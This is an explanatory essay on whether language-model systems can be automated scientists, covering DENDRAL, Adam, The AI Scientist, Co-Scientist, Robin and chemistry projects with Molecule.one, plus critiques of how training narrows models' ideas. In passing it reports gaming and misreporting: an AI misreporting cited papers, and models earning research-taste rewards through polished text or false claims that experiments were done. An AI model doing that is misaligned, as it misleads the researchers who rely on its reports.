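# Can large language models count as automated scientists?

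## What an automated scientist is meant to be, and how language models work

An automated scientist is a computer system that carries out a whole cycle of scientific inquiry, from choosing a question to revising its hypotheses based on the results, without meaningful human help. Engineers were trying to build one decades before large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In the past few years, researchers have used these models to propose hypotheses, write and run analysis code, operate laboratory equipment and draft papers, and some of them call the resulting systems AI scientists. Whether the name fits depends on both what the systems can do and what counts as a scientist.

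### The cycle of inquiry

A simple version of the cycle has six steps. A scientist chooses a question, forms hypotheses that might answer it, derives what each hypothesis predicts, tests the predictions, revises her confidence in the hypotheses and reports what she found, then starts again. In practice, scientists skip steps and do them out of order, but the list helps identify which parts of the work a machine has taken over. A co-scientist is a system that does some of the steps while people do at least one of the others.

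The steps use different kinds of inference. In *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery*, Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues (2010) distinguish deduction, which draws valid conclusions from known facts and rules, from induction, which proposes a general rule, and abduction, which proposes a new particular fact. For example, "This gene makes that enzyme" is an abductive hypothesis, and "Yeast without the gene should grow differently" is a deduction from it. Computer programs could do versions of all this well before 2010. According to Sparkes and colleagues, most of them lacked a closed loop, meaning that they did not design or run their own experiments, or feed the results into the next round.

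### DENDRAL

The first program to apply artificial intelligence to scientific reasoning began at Stanford in 1965. Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist, wanted a real problem he could use to study how hypotheses arise from data. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg suggested working out a molecule's structure from its mass spectrum. Lederberg had a practical interest in the problem because he was designing a spectrometer to look for signs of life on Mars, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Computers, Artificial Intelligence, and Expert Systems in Biomedical Research*.

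A mass spectrometer breaks up a sample's molecules by bombarding them with electrons, then sorts the charged fragments by mass. The chemist has to infer which molecule would have broken into those pieces. *DENDRAL* (Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues, 1993), a retrospective by the makers of the DENDRAL program, describes how the program did this in three stages. A planner searched the spectrum for evidence of particular groups of atoms and turned that evidence into constraints. A generator then listed every arrangement of the atoms that the constraints and the rules of chemical bonding allowed, each exactly once. Finally, a testing program used a theory of how molecules fragment to predict each candidate's spectrum, and compared the prediction with the measured spectrum.

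In one worked example, only the generator runs, and a chemist types in the constraints. It starts from the formula C₁₂H₁₄O and nine other facts, including that the molecule has no rings of three or four atoms. The program first treats some known groups of atoms as single blocks and finds 18 ways of joining everything up. Unpacking one kind of block turns these into 29 structures, because some blocks fit in more than one way round. Unpacking the other kind gives the final 47 candidates. Lindsay and colleagues admit that the list seldom shrank to a single structure, and that a chemist often made the final choice using judgment that had not been codified.

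DENDRAL was therefore a co-scientist. It formed hypotheses and checked them against data, while people picked the molecule and ran the instrument. Its great strength was that anyone could see why it had reached a conclusion. If a structure was missing from the output, a stated constraint had excluded it. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) contrasts DENDRAL with language models for this reason.

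### Adam

Adam, which Ross King's group at Aberystwyth University commissioned at the end of 2005, added a laboratory: a freezer full of yeast strains, liquid handlers, incubators, robot arms and plate readers, all controlled by software that could form hypotheses and plan experiments. In *The Automation of Science*, King, Rowland and colleagues (2009) used Adam to investigate a gap in yeast genetics. Biologists thought that certain chemical reactions took place in yeast, and inferred that yeast must have the enzymes (proteins that speed up particular reactions) to drive them, but they did not know which genes encoded those enzymes. They call such enzymes orphans.

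The paper's *Supporting Online Material* describes one investigation in detail. It concerned an enzyme, abbreviated 2A2OA, that helps fungi make the amino acid lysine. Biochemists had studied the enzyme since the 1950s without establishing which yeast genes encode it.

Adam's database held one gene, from the rat, that encoded the enzyme. The software searched the yeast genome for similar sequences, because genes with a common ancestor often keep the same function. It found three, which gave three hypotheses, one per gene. For each, the software used a logical model of yeast metabolism to predict that, if the gene encodes the enzyme, a strain lacking that gene should respond differently from normal yeast when given a chemical from that part of the lysine pathway. Three suitable chemicals were available.

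The robots then grew both kinds of yeast, with and without each chemical, in 24 repeats of every combination, and measured the cloudiness of the cultures as a stand-in for growth. The differences were too small to see by eye, but a statistical classifier could tell the mutant's response from the normal strain's with, at best, 80, 73 and 74 per cent accuracy for the three genes. King and colleagues put the probability of doing as well on randomly labelled data at under 0.01 per cent for the first gene, 0.8 per cent for the second and 3.3 per cent for the third. The results fitted all three hypotheses. People then purified the three proteins and tested them directly, and each showed the enzyme's activity.

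Across the study, Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 orphan enzymes. Twelve of the hypotheses had no previous evidence and passed the usual statistical threshold of 5 per cent. Six more already had good support in the literature that was missing from Adam's database, so they served as an accidental check on the method. Of the remaining two, one did not meet the threshold and the other was probably wrong.

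Direct protein tests covered only two of the twelve results usually quoted for Adam, because earlier work had already linked the first of the three 2A2OA genes to the enzyme. The other ten rest on growth curves. Two years after publication, King wrote in Scientific American's *Rise of the Robo Scientists* that, as far as he knew, nobody outside his group had tried to reproduce the results. The team used a separate test to demonstrate the repeated cycle, in which each round of results shapes the next. In that test, Adam rediscovered gene functions in a pathway that biologists already understood.

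People chose yeast as the organism and orphan enzymes as the problem, and encoded about 1,200 genes and 800 metabolites in the metabolic model. According to the University of Cambridge, two of its researchers helped to build that model and designed the basic format of the experiments. Once everything was in place, Adam picked the enzymes, genes and experiments, and the hypothesising and testing needed no human thought.

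On a strict reading, Adam was a co-scientist and fell just short of being an automated scientist, because people fixed the kind of question it studied. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) offers a scale of autonomy that handles such cases better than a yes or no. At level 1, a system performs a single bounded task. At level 3, it selects and runs experiments and updates a model, within a question and a range of actions that people have set, which describes Adam well. At level 5, it finds important problems for itself and invents new concepts and methods. The scale measures only human intervention, so, as King points out, a level 3 system may make an important discovery and a level 5 system may produce rubbish.

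### How a language model is made

DENDRAL's developers coded its knowledge of chemistry by hand, and King's team did much the same for yeast, but no one hand-codes this kind of knowledge into a language model.

A large language model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights, typically billions of them. Given a stretch of text, it returns a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Developers train it on an enormous body of text, adjusting the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Formally, they minimise the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over all positions t, where xₜ is the token at position t. Each term is near zero when the model gives the true token a probability near one, and it grows without limit as that probability falls towards zero. Researchers call this self-supervised training because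 the correct answers are already in the text.

Language models are trained to predict what people wrote, including what they got wrong. But knowing some chemistry helps in predicting the next line of a chemistry paper, and models learn a great deal of chemistry through this training.

A model fresh from this stage continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Preference optimisation changes that. In one common version, people compare pairs of answers, and developers use their choices to fit a second model that gives each answer a score r. This model predicts that a rater will prefer answer A to answer B with probability σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. Developers then adjust the language model to produce high-scoring answers without drifting too far from where it started. Its answers become more helpful and more polite, but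 they are tuned to what raters like, which usually but not always matches what is true.

The third kind of training is reinforcement learning against verifiers, which are tools that check answers automatically, such as a proof checker or a set of tests for a piece of code. The model makes many attempts at a problem, often with pages of intermediate working. The verifier marks them, and training then adjusts the model to make the successful attempts more likely. The mark usually depends only on the final answer, so a lucky guess after bad working earns the same credit as a sound derivation. The method has helped most in mathematics and programming, where marking takes little time or money. A proof checker can often check a proof in seconds, whereas one of Adam's growth experiments could take five days.

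Developers normally fix a model's weights after training, so a new experimental result doesn't change them. Any new information the model uses during an investigation has to be in its context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at one time. The largest windows now hold the equivalent of several long books. A long research project produces more than that in data, code and notes, which means choosing what to keep, what to summarise and what to leave out.

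### What a scaffold adds

A scaffold is the software around a model that supplies its tools, memory and prompts. The model and scaffold together make an agent, a system that acts in repeated steps towards a goal.

Ríos-García and colleagues describe the basic arrangement as a loop. Suppose the task is to identify an unknown compound, as DENDRAL's was. The scaffold gives the model a description of the problem and a list of available instruments. The model outputs a request for, say, an infrared spectrum. The software detects the request, runs the instrument or a simulation of it, adds the output to the conversation and calls the model again. The loop repeats until the model gives an answer or the run meets another stopping condition. More elaborate scaffolds keep notes in files, or use other copies of the model to plan and criticise. The AI Scientist, which automates machine-learning research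 from idea to written paper, is one such system.

A scaffold lets a language model run experiments, which it could not do by predicting text alone, but it does not change the model's weights. Language-model agents also store hypotheses differently from older systems. Adam stored a hypothesis as an entry linking a named gene to a numbered class of enzyme, which the software could look up, test and count as confirmed or refuted. In a language-model agent, a hypothesis is usually a sentence somewhere in the conversation, and later steps may not take it into account unless the scaffold keeps a separate record.

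### Three questions in one word

To call a system a scientist is to make at least three claims at once, and Adam shows how they come apart.

Adam produced modest scientific results. King and colleagues considered the objection that these findings were already implicit in how people had set up the problem, and replied that the knowledge was "of a modest kind" but not trivial.

Whether a system reasons scientifically is a separate question from whether its results are correct. Adam, for example, reasoned in an orderly way but probably made a mistake when its software concluded that a gene called BCY1 encodes the enzyme glutaminase. The evidence looked strong, since all 11 chemicals it tried had the predicted kind of effect. But other experiments had shown that the gene helps to regulate enzymes, which might by itself explain the growth pattern. Adam could not have considered this explanation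 because its model of metabolism did not include regulation, and people could trace the fault to that gap. A system can also reach a correct answer while ignoring half of what it measured. Ríos-García and colleagues argue that tests which score only the outcome will miss this, and that the process behind a result determines whether anyone is justified in believing it.

An automated scientist may also be judged by its standing, meaning whether others can credit it as the author of a claim, hold it responsible when the claim fails, and treat it as a colleague. Aberystwyth University's *Supporting Online Material for the paper "The Automation of Science"* lists who did what on the 2009 study and names ADAM for "automated experimentation", but the paper's thirteen authors are all human.

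People who disagree about whether language models can be scientists tend to weigh these questions differently, and they fall roughly into three camps. One holds that the systems already do science, because their results would count as science if a person had produced them. Another holds that present systems are poorly designed for scientific reasoning, but that a different design could succeed. The third holds that being a scientist involves working with laboratories and colleagues and being accountable for the work, which a model could not do alone.

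## The case that language-model systems already do science

Scientists mostly judge each other's work without asking how the author thought of it. A referee checks whether a paper's method supports its conclusion and whether anyone has shown the result before. Other chemists test a reported reaction by trying it themselves. People who think language-model systems already do science want to judge these systems' work the same way.

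People who make this case usually also point to the trend. Humans did nearly everything in the early projects and do less in recent ones, and switching to a newer model tends to improve the research. Jeff Clune, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia (UBC), expects this to go much further. In UBC's *Researchers create an “AI Scientist” that conducts its own scientific research* (2026), he imagines communities of AI agents that build on one another's discoveries, as human scientists do.

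One sound result is enough to show that a system can contribute to science. Showing that the system is an automated scientist also requires evidence of what people did between the first prompt and the final paper.

### Research that runs on a computer

Clune helped build The AI Scientist with researchers at the Tokyo company Sakana AI, the Vector Institute in Toronto and the University of Oxford. The system works only on machine learning, where an experiment is a program, so the whole research cycle can run without a laboratory. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada et al., 2026), published in Nature, divides the system's work into four phases.

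In the first, a language model builds an archive of research directions, each with a hypothesis and a plan for testing it. The model's input for each new entry includes the earlier ones, which discourages repeats. It also searches a database of published papers so that it can drop ideas too close to existing work.

The second phase is a tree search over experiments. The model writes several versions of a program that would test the idea, and the scaffold runs them. When a version crashes, the model reads the error message and tries to fix it. When several versions run without crashing, a model compares their results and picks the most promising one to branch from. The search first gets a basic version working, then looks for better settings, then runs the main experiments, and finally runs ablations, which remove one component at a time to see which of them matter. The software also repeats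 some runs with different random starting values to measure how much the results vary by chance.

The model then writes the paper from its notes and plots and looks up related work to cite. A model that can read images checks the figures. Finally, an automated reviewer, also a language model, scores the manuscript against a conference's reviewing guidelines. Scripps AI Enablement's *AI Scientist (Sakana)* puts the first version of this reviewer at about 69 per cent balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of accepted papers that the reviewer accepts and the share of rejected papers that it rejects, so tossing a coin would score 50 per cent.

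To test the system against human reviewers, the team submitted three of the system's papers to "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", a workshop that welcomes negative results, at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. The organisers had agreed to the experiment, and the reviewers knew that some submissions might come from an AI but not which ones. One paper reported that a method for encouraging neural networks to combine simple parts into larger wholes had not worked. It received scores of 6, 7 and 6, enough for acceptance, and the team then withdrew it, as planned for any accepted paper. *The AI Scientist takes a big step toward end-to-end automation*, an article in The Brighter Side of News, observes that the paper's subject mattered less than the fact that it had passed peer review.

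The workshop accepted about 70 per cent of submissions. People chose three of The AI Scientist's papers to submit, and one was accepted. If three typical submissions each had an independent 70 per cent chance, at least one would be accepted 97 per cent of the time (1 − 0.3³), and on average two would be. The team judged that none of the three met the standard of the main conference, which accepts about a third of submissions. So the system can write a paper that experts will accept at a less selective venue, but three hand-picked papers give almost no idea of how often it can do so.

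The papers are also old for this field, since the models behind them date from late 2024 and developers have since replaced those models several times. That makes the team's other main finding more important to the argument from the trend. The researchers ran the system on a series of models, graded the papers with the automated reviewer, and found that quality rose with the capability of the underlying model. Sakana AI describes the year-and-a-half project as a series of phases shaped by the development of new models.

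The weak point here is the grader, a language model that might reward newer models for writing more fluently. Some of the rise could therefore reflect better presentation rather than better research. Human reviewers could settle this by grading papers from old and new models without knowing which was which. The workshop test had only three papers, far too few to settle the question.

Some research can be judged by a score instead of a reviewer's taste. Google's Empirical Research Assistance (ERA) writes and scores thousands of variations of a program in parallel to find a better one. According to Tech Times' *Gemini for Science Launches With Peer-Reviewed Benchmarks* (2026), it produced 14 models for forecasting COVID-19 hospital admissions that beat the official ensemble of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which pools the forecasts of professional teams. It also found 40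 methods for analysing data from single cells that outranked the best human-made methods on a public leaderboard. These are strong results that specialists had been trying to get. But specialists had also decided what to forecast and how to score the forecasts, which is a large part of the science.

### Drug candidates

Google's Co-Scientist produces hypotheses and leaves the testing to people. A researcher types in a goal, and several copies of a model, each with a different role, search the literature and propose hypotheses. Other copies criticise them, combine the better ones and write new versions.

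Co-Scientist ranks the hypotheses in a tournament. Two at a time, it sets them against each other in a simulated debate, and a model picks the winner. The results feed into an Elo rating, the system chess players use. If hypothesis A has rating R_A and hypothesis B has R_B, the expected chance that A wins is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

so a lead of 100 points means winning about 64 per cent of the time. After each match the winner takes points from the loser, and takes more if the win was unexpected. The ratings let Co-Scientist spend most of its computing on the hypotheses that look best. They still only record which arguments a language model finds better, and so the laboratory results carry most of the weight.

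In *Towards an AI co-scientist* (2025), Gottweis, Weng and colleagues at Google used an AI co-scientist built on Gemini 2.0 to look for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. The system suggested 30 candidates. Cancer experts narrowed the list, laboratory workers tested five of the drugs on leukaemia cells, and three had some positive effect. That success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how five drugs chosen by the same experts on their own would have done.

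Researchers at Stanford's medical school used Co-Scientist to look for treatments for liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue, and it led them to vorinostat, a drug already approved for cancer. According to the Tech Times report, vorinostat cut one set of disease-related changes by 91 per cent in hepatic organoids, which are small pieces of liver-like tissue grown from cells. These were changes in how the cells package their DNA in response to a protein that promotes scarring. The result is a good reason to study the drug further, but it doesn't show whether the drug helps patients.

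The name Co-Scientist is modest, and Google DeepMind (2026) presents the system as a tool for individual researchers. But Google took its abilities seriously enough to commission independent tests of whether people could misuse it for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear purposes, and it added software to flag unethical research goals.

Robin, from the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse in San Francisco, comes closer to the full cycle because it also analyses the results of its experiments. Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues described it in *Robin* (2025), when it ran on models from spring of that year. They gave it the name of a disease, dry age-related macular degeneration, which is a common cause of blindness. Robin used the literature to propose a treatment that might help cells at the back of the eye clear away debris, and it ranked drugs that might do this. People tested some of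 these drugs on cells in the laboratory.

Robin's data-analysis agent then found from the measurements that one compound, which blocks an enzyme called ROCK, made the cells clear more debris. Robin suggested measuring which genes the compound switched on or off. That experiment pointed to a gene for a protein that pumps fats out of cells, a possible new drug target. In a second round, Robin proposed more candidates, the best of which was ripasudil, a ROCK inhibitor that doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma.

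With Robin, as with Adam, the results of one round shaped the next. Unlike Adam, Robin had no laboratory, so people did the bench work. But Robin could start from the name of a disease, while Adam could work only on the part of yeast biology that people had encoded for it.

### Two chemistry projects

In 2026 the Polish start-up Molecule.one supplied the missing laboratory. Its platform, Maria, combines chemistry models with a robotic laboratory that can run thousands of very small reactions. The company worked first with OpenAI and then with Google DeepMind. In both projects, a general-purpose language model proposed the topic.

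The OpenAI project, announced in June, used GPT-5.4. The model suggested working on Chan–Lam coupling, which uses copper to join a ring of carbon atoms to nitrogen, and specifically on a version that medicinal chemists want but that gives poor yields. It hypothesised that a mild TEMPO-type oxidant would raise the yield and reduce side products. Maria turned this into experiments and ran 10,080 reactions in two rounds. GPT-5.4 reanalysed the data from the first round and proposed the second. R&D World's *OpenAI and Molecule.one report a near-autonomous AI chemist* reports that the average yield rose from 16.6 to 25.2 per cent. When human chemists repeated 14 of the reactions by hand at a larger scale, 11 gave more product than before, and the yield more than doubled in eight of those.

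The repetition by hand matters more than the size of the average gain because it shows that the effect was not an artifact of tiny automated reactions. Piotr Byrski, Molecule.one's chief executive, also told R&D World that four outside chemists had judged the finding new enough to publish. He said his scientists wrote the prompts, approved the experiments with minor corrections and wrote the manuscript. In *The future of autonomous science may be both human-like and machine-like*, his co-founder Stan Jastrzębski still describes the system as having worked largely autonomously on a very open-ended research objective. OpenAI itself writes of AI systems becoming "valuable partners to scientists", which is a claim about co-scientists rather than automated scientists.

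The Google DeepMind project began on 2 October 2026 and used Gemini 4 Argon. Molecule.one lists the primary report, "Near Autonomous Discovery of One-pot Carbon–Carbon Bond Formation", as a preprint, a paper posted before peer review. The developers chose the word "near" themselves, and the sequence of events shows that the qualification was needed.

People gave the system a short brief to look for valuable new reagents that would make new kinds of reaction possible. To keep the cost down, all the steps had to take place in one pot. Within three days, the system had an idea and a detailed plan. If a chemist can delete a nitrogen atom that sits between two carbon atoms, the carbons can bond directly to each other. Chemists call this kind of change to a molecule's framework skeletal editing. The system proposed using it to join two common building blocks by a carbon–carbon bond, which would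 give structures found in many medicines.

IT之家's *从提出构想到试验分析，AI 已能自主推进化学发现*, a Chinese account of TechCrunch's reporting, describes what happened next. On 12 October, Maria planned 384 experiments in half an hour, and chemists adjusted the plan before the robots started. The first round mostly failed. The reactions made some promising intermediate products, but the nitrogen did not move. Chemists analysed the products and found that two ingredients in nearly all the experiments reacted badly with each other, which neither the people nor the AI had expected.

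One of the 384 experiments had worked, and it did not contain the clashing pair. The chemists ran some checks of their own, then handed the planning back to Gemini and Maria, with instructions to replace the troublesome ingredient and vary the other conditions. In the next round, 37 of 96 attempts succeeded. UA.News' *Google and Molecule.one use AI to find a chemical reaction* reports that six of seven one-pot reactions in the last round gave the intended product. According to Molecule.one's *Chemistry AI for Autonomous Discovery*, the whole project took 31 days.

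Inc. Russia reports that the team made 52 compounds using a reagent less than a tenth of the price of a specialised alternative, and that 39 of the compounds had no exact match in two large commercial catalogues. The catalogue search is a weak test of novelty, since a compound that differs from a listed one by a single atom would pass. The reaction itself is better evidence, as it worked on a wide range of starting materials by 1 November. It is still unknown whether the reaction is useful to industry.

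The AI chose a direction that chemists care about, planned the experiments and saw them through to a working reaction. But the project depended on working out why the first round had failed, and chemists did that. Maria and Gemini might have found the reason without help by comparing the one success with the 383 other experiments, but the chemists wanted the reaction to work and stepped in, so nobody knows. The researchers also found that the AI had misreported some of the papers it cited.

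### Claims from inside the AI companies

Other claims concern the companies' own research, which outsiders cannot easily inspect. In "Research acceleration", a September 2026 post, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out, under human direction, well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI made the measurements itself. Help Net Security's "OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI" adds that more than half of the successful agent tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still needed a person to intervene.

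The same month, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development its model Claude does. In a post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company says Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the work as of August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. "Leads" means the work reached level AL4 on the index, with people still supervising. This figure is self-reported too, and Anthropic notes that its own models made the ratings.

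If the ratings are even roughly right, the rise is very fast. But a share of work depends on how the work is divided. A model could lead a quarter of the projects by taking over many small, routine investigations, while people keep the few that decide what the company builds next. Both companies also say that people direct or supervise the work. "Intern" is a fair word for the model's role, because an intern in a laboratory may do real science, but someone else has usually picked the problem and will notice if the results look wrong.

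### Who did what

Supporters also cite mathematical proofs and a disputed enzyme finding. The debate over these is mostly about whether the results are new, while the debate over the cases above is about how much of the work people did. The table includes Adam for comparison.

| Case | Chose the question | Designed the work | Carried it out | Interpreted the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam (2009) | People chose yeast and orphan enzymes; Adam picked the enzymes and genes | Adam, in a format people had set | Robots | Adam; people then tested some of the proteins |
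| The AI Scientist (models of late 2024) | The system, within a workshop's theme | The system | The system, on computers | The system; people chose which papers to submit |
| Co-Scientist on leukaemia (Gemini 2.0) | People | The system proposed drugs; experts narrowed the list | People | People |
| Robin (models of early 2025) | People named the disease; Robin chose the mechanism | Robin | People | Robin |
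| GPT-5.4 with Maria (June 2026) | GPT-5.4, from prompts people wrote | GPT-5.4 and Maria, with minor human corrections | Robots; people repeated some reactions by hand | GPT-5.4 and Maria; people wrote the paper |
| Gemini 4 Argon with Maria (October 2026) | The system, within a short brief | The system; chemists adjusted the plan | Robots; chemists ran extra checks | Maria; chemists found out why the first round failed |

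The obvious objection is that people still did the decisive work. They wrote the briefs, approved the plans, explained the failures and decided what was good enough to show. Selection alone can make a system look better than it is. If a system writes one good paper in twenty and a skilled reader picks that one to submit, the system will look excellent, but much of the skill will be the reader's. Companies also select when they announce the projects that worked and seldom mention how many did not. Some of the human work is also easy to miss. *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) reports on automated laboratories that run around the clock and, as its title indicates, rely on graduate students to fix them.

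The reply is that human scientists don't do everything either. A professor may choose the question, a postdoctoral researcher design the experiment, a technician run it and a statistician analyse the data, while colleagues and reviewers catch mistakes. The postdoc still counts as a scientist even though the professor chose the topic. On this view, it shouldn't count against a model that a chemist noticed two ingredients didn't mix, since the chemists had also missed the problem beforehand.

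This argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks the systems contribute nothing. On some steps, they have done work that would earn a person authorship. But it gives weaker support to the claim that they are automated scientists. Laboratories divide up work because it is efficient, and a professor who leaves the lab work to her students can usually still work out why an experiment went wrong. To find out what a model would have done without human help, researchers would have to run the same projects with and without human corrections and report every attempt, including the failures. Nobody did this for any of the cases in the table.

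Supporters also reply that people are doing less of the work, and they have a point about choosing the question. In 2023, researchers at Berkeley and Google DeepMind gave an AI-run laboratory a list of 57 materials to make, and it made 36 of them. IT之家 notes that people had supplied the idea. In 2026, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 4 Argon both proposed their own topics. The rest of the table shows a less clear trend. The June project took three months to get from idea to preprint. The October project took a third as long, but chemists did more to rescue it. Adam needed less help during its investigations in 2009 than Co-Scientist did in 2025.

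The range of subjects has clearly grown. King's team had to encode yeast metabolism by hand before Adam could form a hypothesis, while GPT-5.4 could start on an open question in chemistry from a prompt. The labour that language models have most clearly removed is building a new robot scientist for every field.

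## The case that current systems are built wrongly for science

Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that a language model could be capable enough for scientific work and still unable to do it alone, because of what its developers trained it on and what they rewarded. They accept that today's agents already work as co-scientists and don't think AI scientists are impossible. But they trace the agents' faults to training and deployment, so they don't expect larger models or better scaffolds to fix them.

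The argument covers only the natural sciences. Bisht and colleagues don't dispute claims of autonomy in mathematics, where a proof checker quickly exposes mistakes. They think the problem gets worse as it takes longer and costs more to find out that an idea is wrong.

Their running example is the search for a solid battery electrolyte. The electrolyte, which lithium ions cross as they move between a battery's electrodes, is usually a liquid, and many groups want to replace it with a solid. A good candidate has to let ions through quickly, remain stable next to the electrodes, and be possible to manufacture in bulk. No single number that a computer can calculate covers all of this. A standard quantum-mechanical calculation takes hours and gives only a rough guide to whether a material is stable. Trying to make the material can take months, and someone then has to interpret the result.

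### Who chooses the problem

MatterGen, an AI system that generates candidate materials, can aim for whatever property its users specify. For an electrolyte, that could be how well it conducts ions, how it behaves where it touches the electrode, or how easily a factory could produce it. Bisht and colleagues point out that before the system starts, people have to decide which of these is holding the field back.

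They also think AI makes people worse at it. They cite the McNamara fallacy, named after the US defence secretary who judged progress in the Vietnam War by numbers such as enemy dead. People who commit it measure what is easy to measure and end up treating the rest as if it did not exist. Conductivity is easy to score and recyclability is not, so researchers on a project built around an AI system will tend to pursue conductivity.

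Proponents of this view cite a study of 41.3 million papers by Hao and colleagues (2026). Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as other scientists and received nearly five times as many citations, but the range of topics studied shrank by 4.63 per cent. These results fit the argument, but they concern people using many kinds of AI tools. The study doesn't test whether an agent working alone would choose worse problems than a person.

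Agents now choose some of their own problems. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 4 Argon both proposed the topics of their chemistry projects, so the choice is no longer made entirely before the system starts. But people had already decided that the topic would be a chemical reaction suited to Maria's robotic laboratory. Bisht and colleagues call this technology-push, in which researchers look for problems that fit a powerful tool instead of asking what the field needs.

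Developers can also train a model to choose better. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) describes a model that reads a paper and proposes several follow-up ideas. A second model compares the ideas two at a time and picks the one likely to have more impact. If there are G ideas, the reward for idea i is

rᵢ = (number of other ideas it beats) / (G − 1),

so an idea that beats three of its four rivals earns 0.75. Training then makes high-scoring kinds of idea more common.

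This gives a model something like a preference among problems, but the reward is again a numerical proxy for a judgment that is hard to measure. *TIGER* (2026), which describes training a model on one researcher's tastes, warns that a model can earn such rewards with polished descriptions, repackaged literature or false claims that an experiment has already been done.

### What published papers leave out

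Papers report what worked. They seldom mention the recipes that failed, or practical details such as a recipe working only with powder from one supplier. Language models learn science mostly from published text, so they miss much of this information.

Bisht and colleagues distinguish two gaps in the published literature. One is tacit knowledge, which practitioners have but don't or can't write down. In electrolyte research, it includes knowing which standard recipes leave unwanted compounds in the product, and which reported conductivities owe more to the shape of the sample than to the material. An experienced researcher may see that a curve looks wrong without being able to say why. The other gap is knowledge of failures. Several groups may have tried a family of materials and dropped it without publishing, so a model trained on the literature would have no record of those attempts.

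Models predict measurably less well when failed experiments are missing from their training data. Strieth-Kalthoff and colleagues (2022), whose work Bisht and colleagues summarise, trained models to predict the outcomes of chemical reactions from between 37,000 and 190,000 published examples of each reaction type. Their errors averaged 15 per cent or more, compared with roughly 5 per cent for models trained on experiments that chemists had varied systematically. To find out why, the researchers gave a good data set the same excess of successes as the literature, and the correlation between predicted and actual outcomes fell from 0.78 to 0.49.

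Training on failed reactions can improve a model's predictions when it has few successful ones to learn from. Toniato and colleagues (2025) started with a model trained on 396,145 reactions from US patents, which predicted the products of one family of reactions with 52.9 per cent accuracy. Further training on 22 successful reactions raised this to only 54.9 per cent. When they used reinforcement learning and added 748 artificially generated failures, accuracy reached 58.6 per cent. With 220 successes instead of 22, ordinary training on the successes did better than reinforcement learning with failures.

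These were specialised chemistry models, not general-purpose agents, but there is little reason to think a larger model can recover failures nobody wrote down. But the gap may be easier to close than the argument implies. An automated laboratory records every run, and the first round of the October project with Maria produced 383 failures. Tacit knowledge is harder to collect, because the people who have it often can't put it into words.

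Another worry about training on the literature is that a model learns the consensus along with the facts. In 1982, Daniel Shechtman saw a diffraction pattern with a fivefold symmetry that crystallographers believed impossible. He was right, and later won a Nobel Prize for the discovery. Bisht and colleagues think a statistical model would probably have discarded the pattern. They may be right, but many of Shechtman's colleagues also rejected his finding for years.

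### Training towards agreement

Preference optimisation may make this worse. Raters tend to like answers that sound right to them, and a hypothesis that contradicts their beliefs often sounds wrong. Bisht and colleagues cite Kirk and colleagues (2023), who found that this kind of training reduces the variety of a model's answers.

The mathematics shows how strong the effect can be. If r is the score that stands in for raters' preferences and β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting point, the ideal solution gives each answer y the probability

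p_new(y) ∝ p_old(y) · e^(r(y)/β).

Suppose two hypotheses were equally likely before training, raters' preferences put one a single point ahead, and β is 0.25. The favoured hypothesis then becomes e⁴, or about 55, times as likely as the other, even though raters preferred it only modestly. Real training only approximates this solution, and developers choose β, so the number is an illustration.

Bisht and colleagues predict that, for batteries, models will keep suggesting LLZO and NASICON, two well-studied families of electrolyte, and neglect less familiar chemistry. They present this as a concern and report no test of it on electrolytes.

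Other researchers have compared models before and after this stage of training. In *The Alignment Tax* (2026), two versions of Qwen3-14B answered each factual question ten times, and the answers were grouped by shared wording. The version that had only learned to predict text averaged 9.26 groups per question, while the version trained to follow instructions and please raters averaged 3.58. Some of the lost variety may have been wrong answers. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) reports that the untuned version of the much older Llama-3-8B was about three times as diverse as the tuned version, but an automatic scorer rated the tuned version's answers almost six times as high.

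Training steps other than preference optimisation can also narrow a model's outputs. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) tracks two versions of a model through the same sequence of training stages. One version lost most of its variety while learning to imitate sample answers, before any preference training. The other lost most of its variety when developers trained it on pairs of answers in which one was marked as better.

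### The hypothesis experiment

Bisht and colleagues tested whether different models would converge on the same scientific ideas. They used 12 models, three each from Anthropic, Google, Moonshot AI and OpenAI, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Kimi K3 and GPT-5. They based the test on 50 papers from a 2025 workshop on AI for materials discovery and 52 papers that PLOS Biology published between April and June 2026.

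Each model did two tasks. In the first, it read a summary of a paper's experiments and had to work out the hypothesis behind them. Good answers should agree, so this task served as a baseline. In the second, the model read the whole paper and proposed a new hypothesis that went beyond it. These answers should ideally vary more. Each model did each task ten times per paper without seeing its earlier answers, and together the models produced 24,480 hypotheses.

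To compare the answers, the researchers used an embedding model, which turns a piece of text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar content get similar lists. If a and b are two such lists, their cosine similarity is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|).

It is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have nothing in common.

The other measure, the Vendi score, estimates how many distinct ideas a set contains. For ten hypotheses, one makes a ten-by-ten table of their similarities, divides every entry by ten and finds the table's eigenvalues λ₁ to λ₁₀, which describe how the variation is spread over independent directions. The score is

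exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ).

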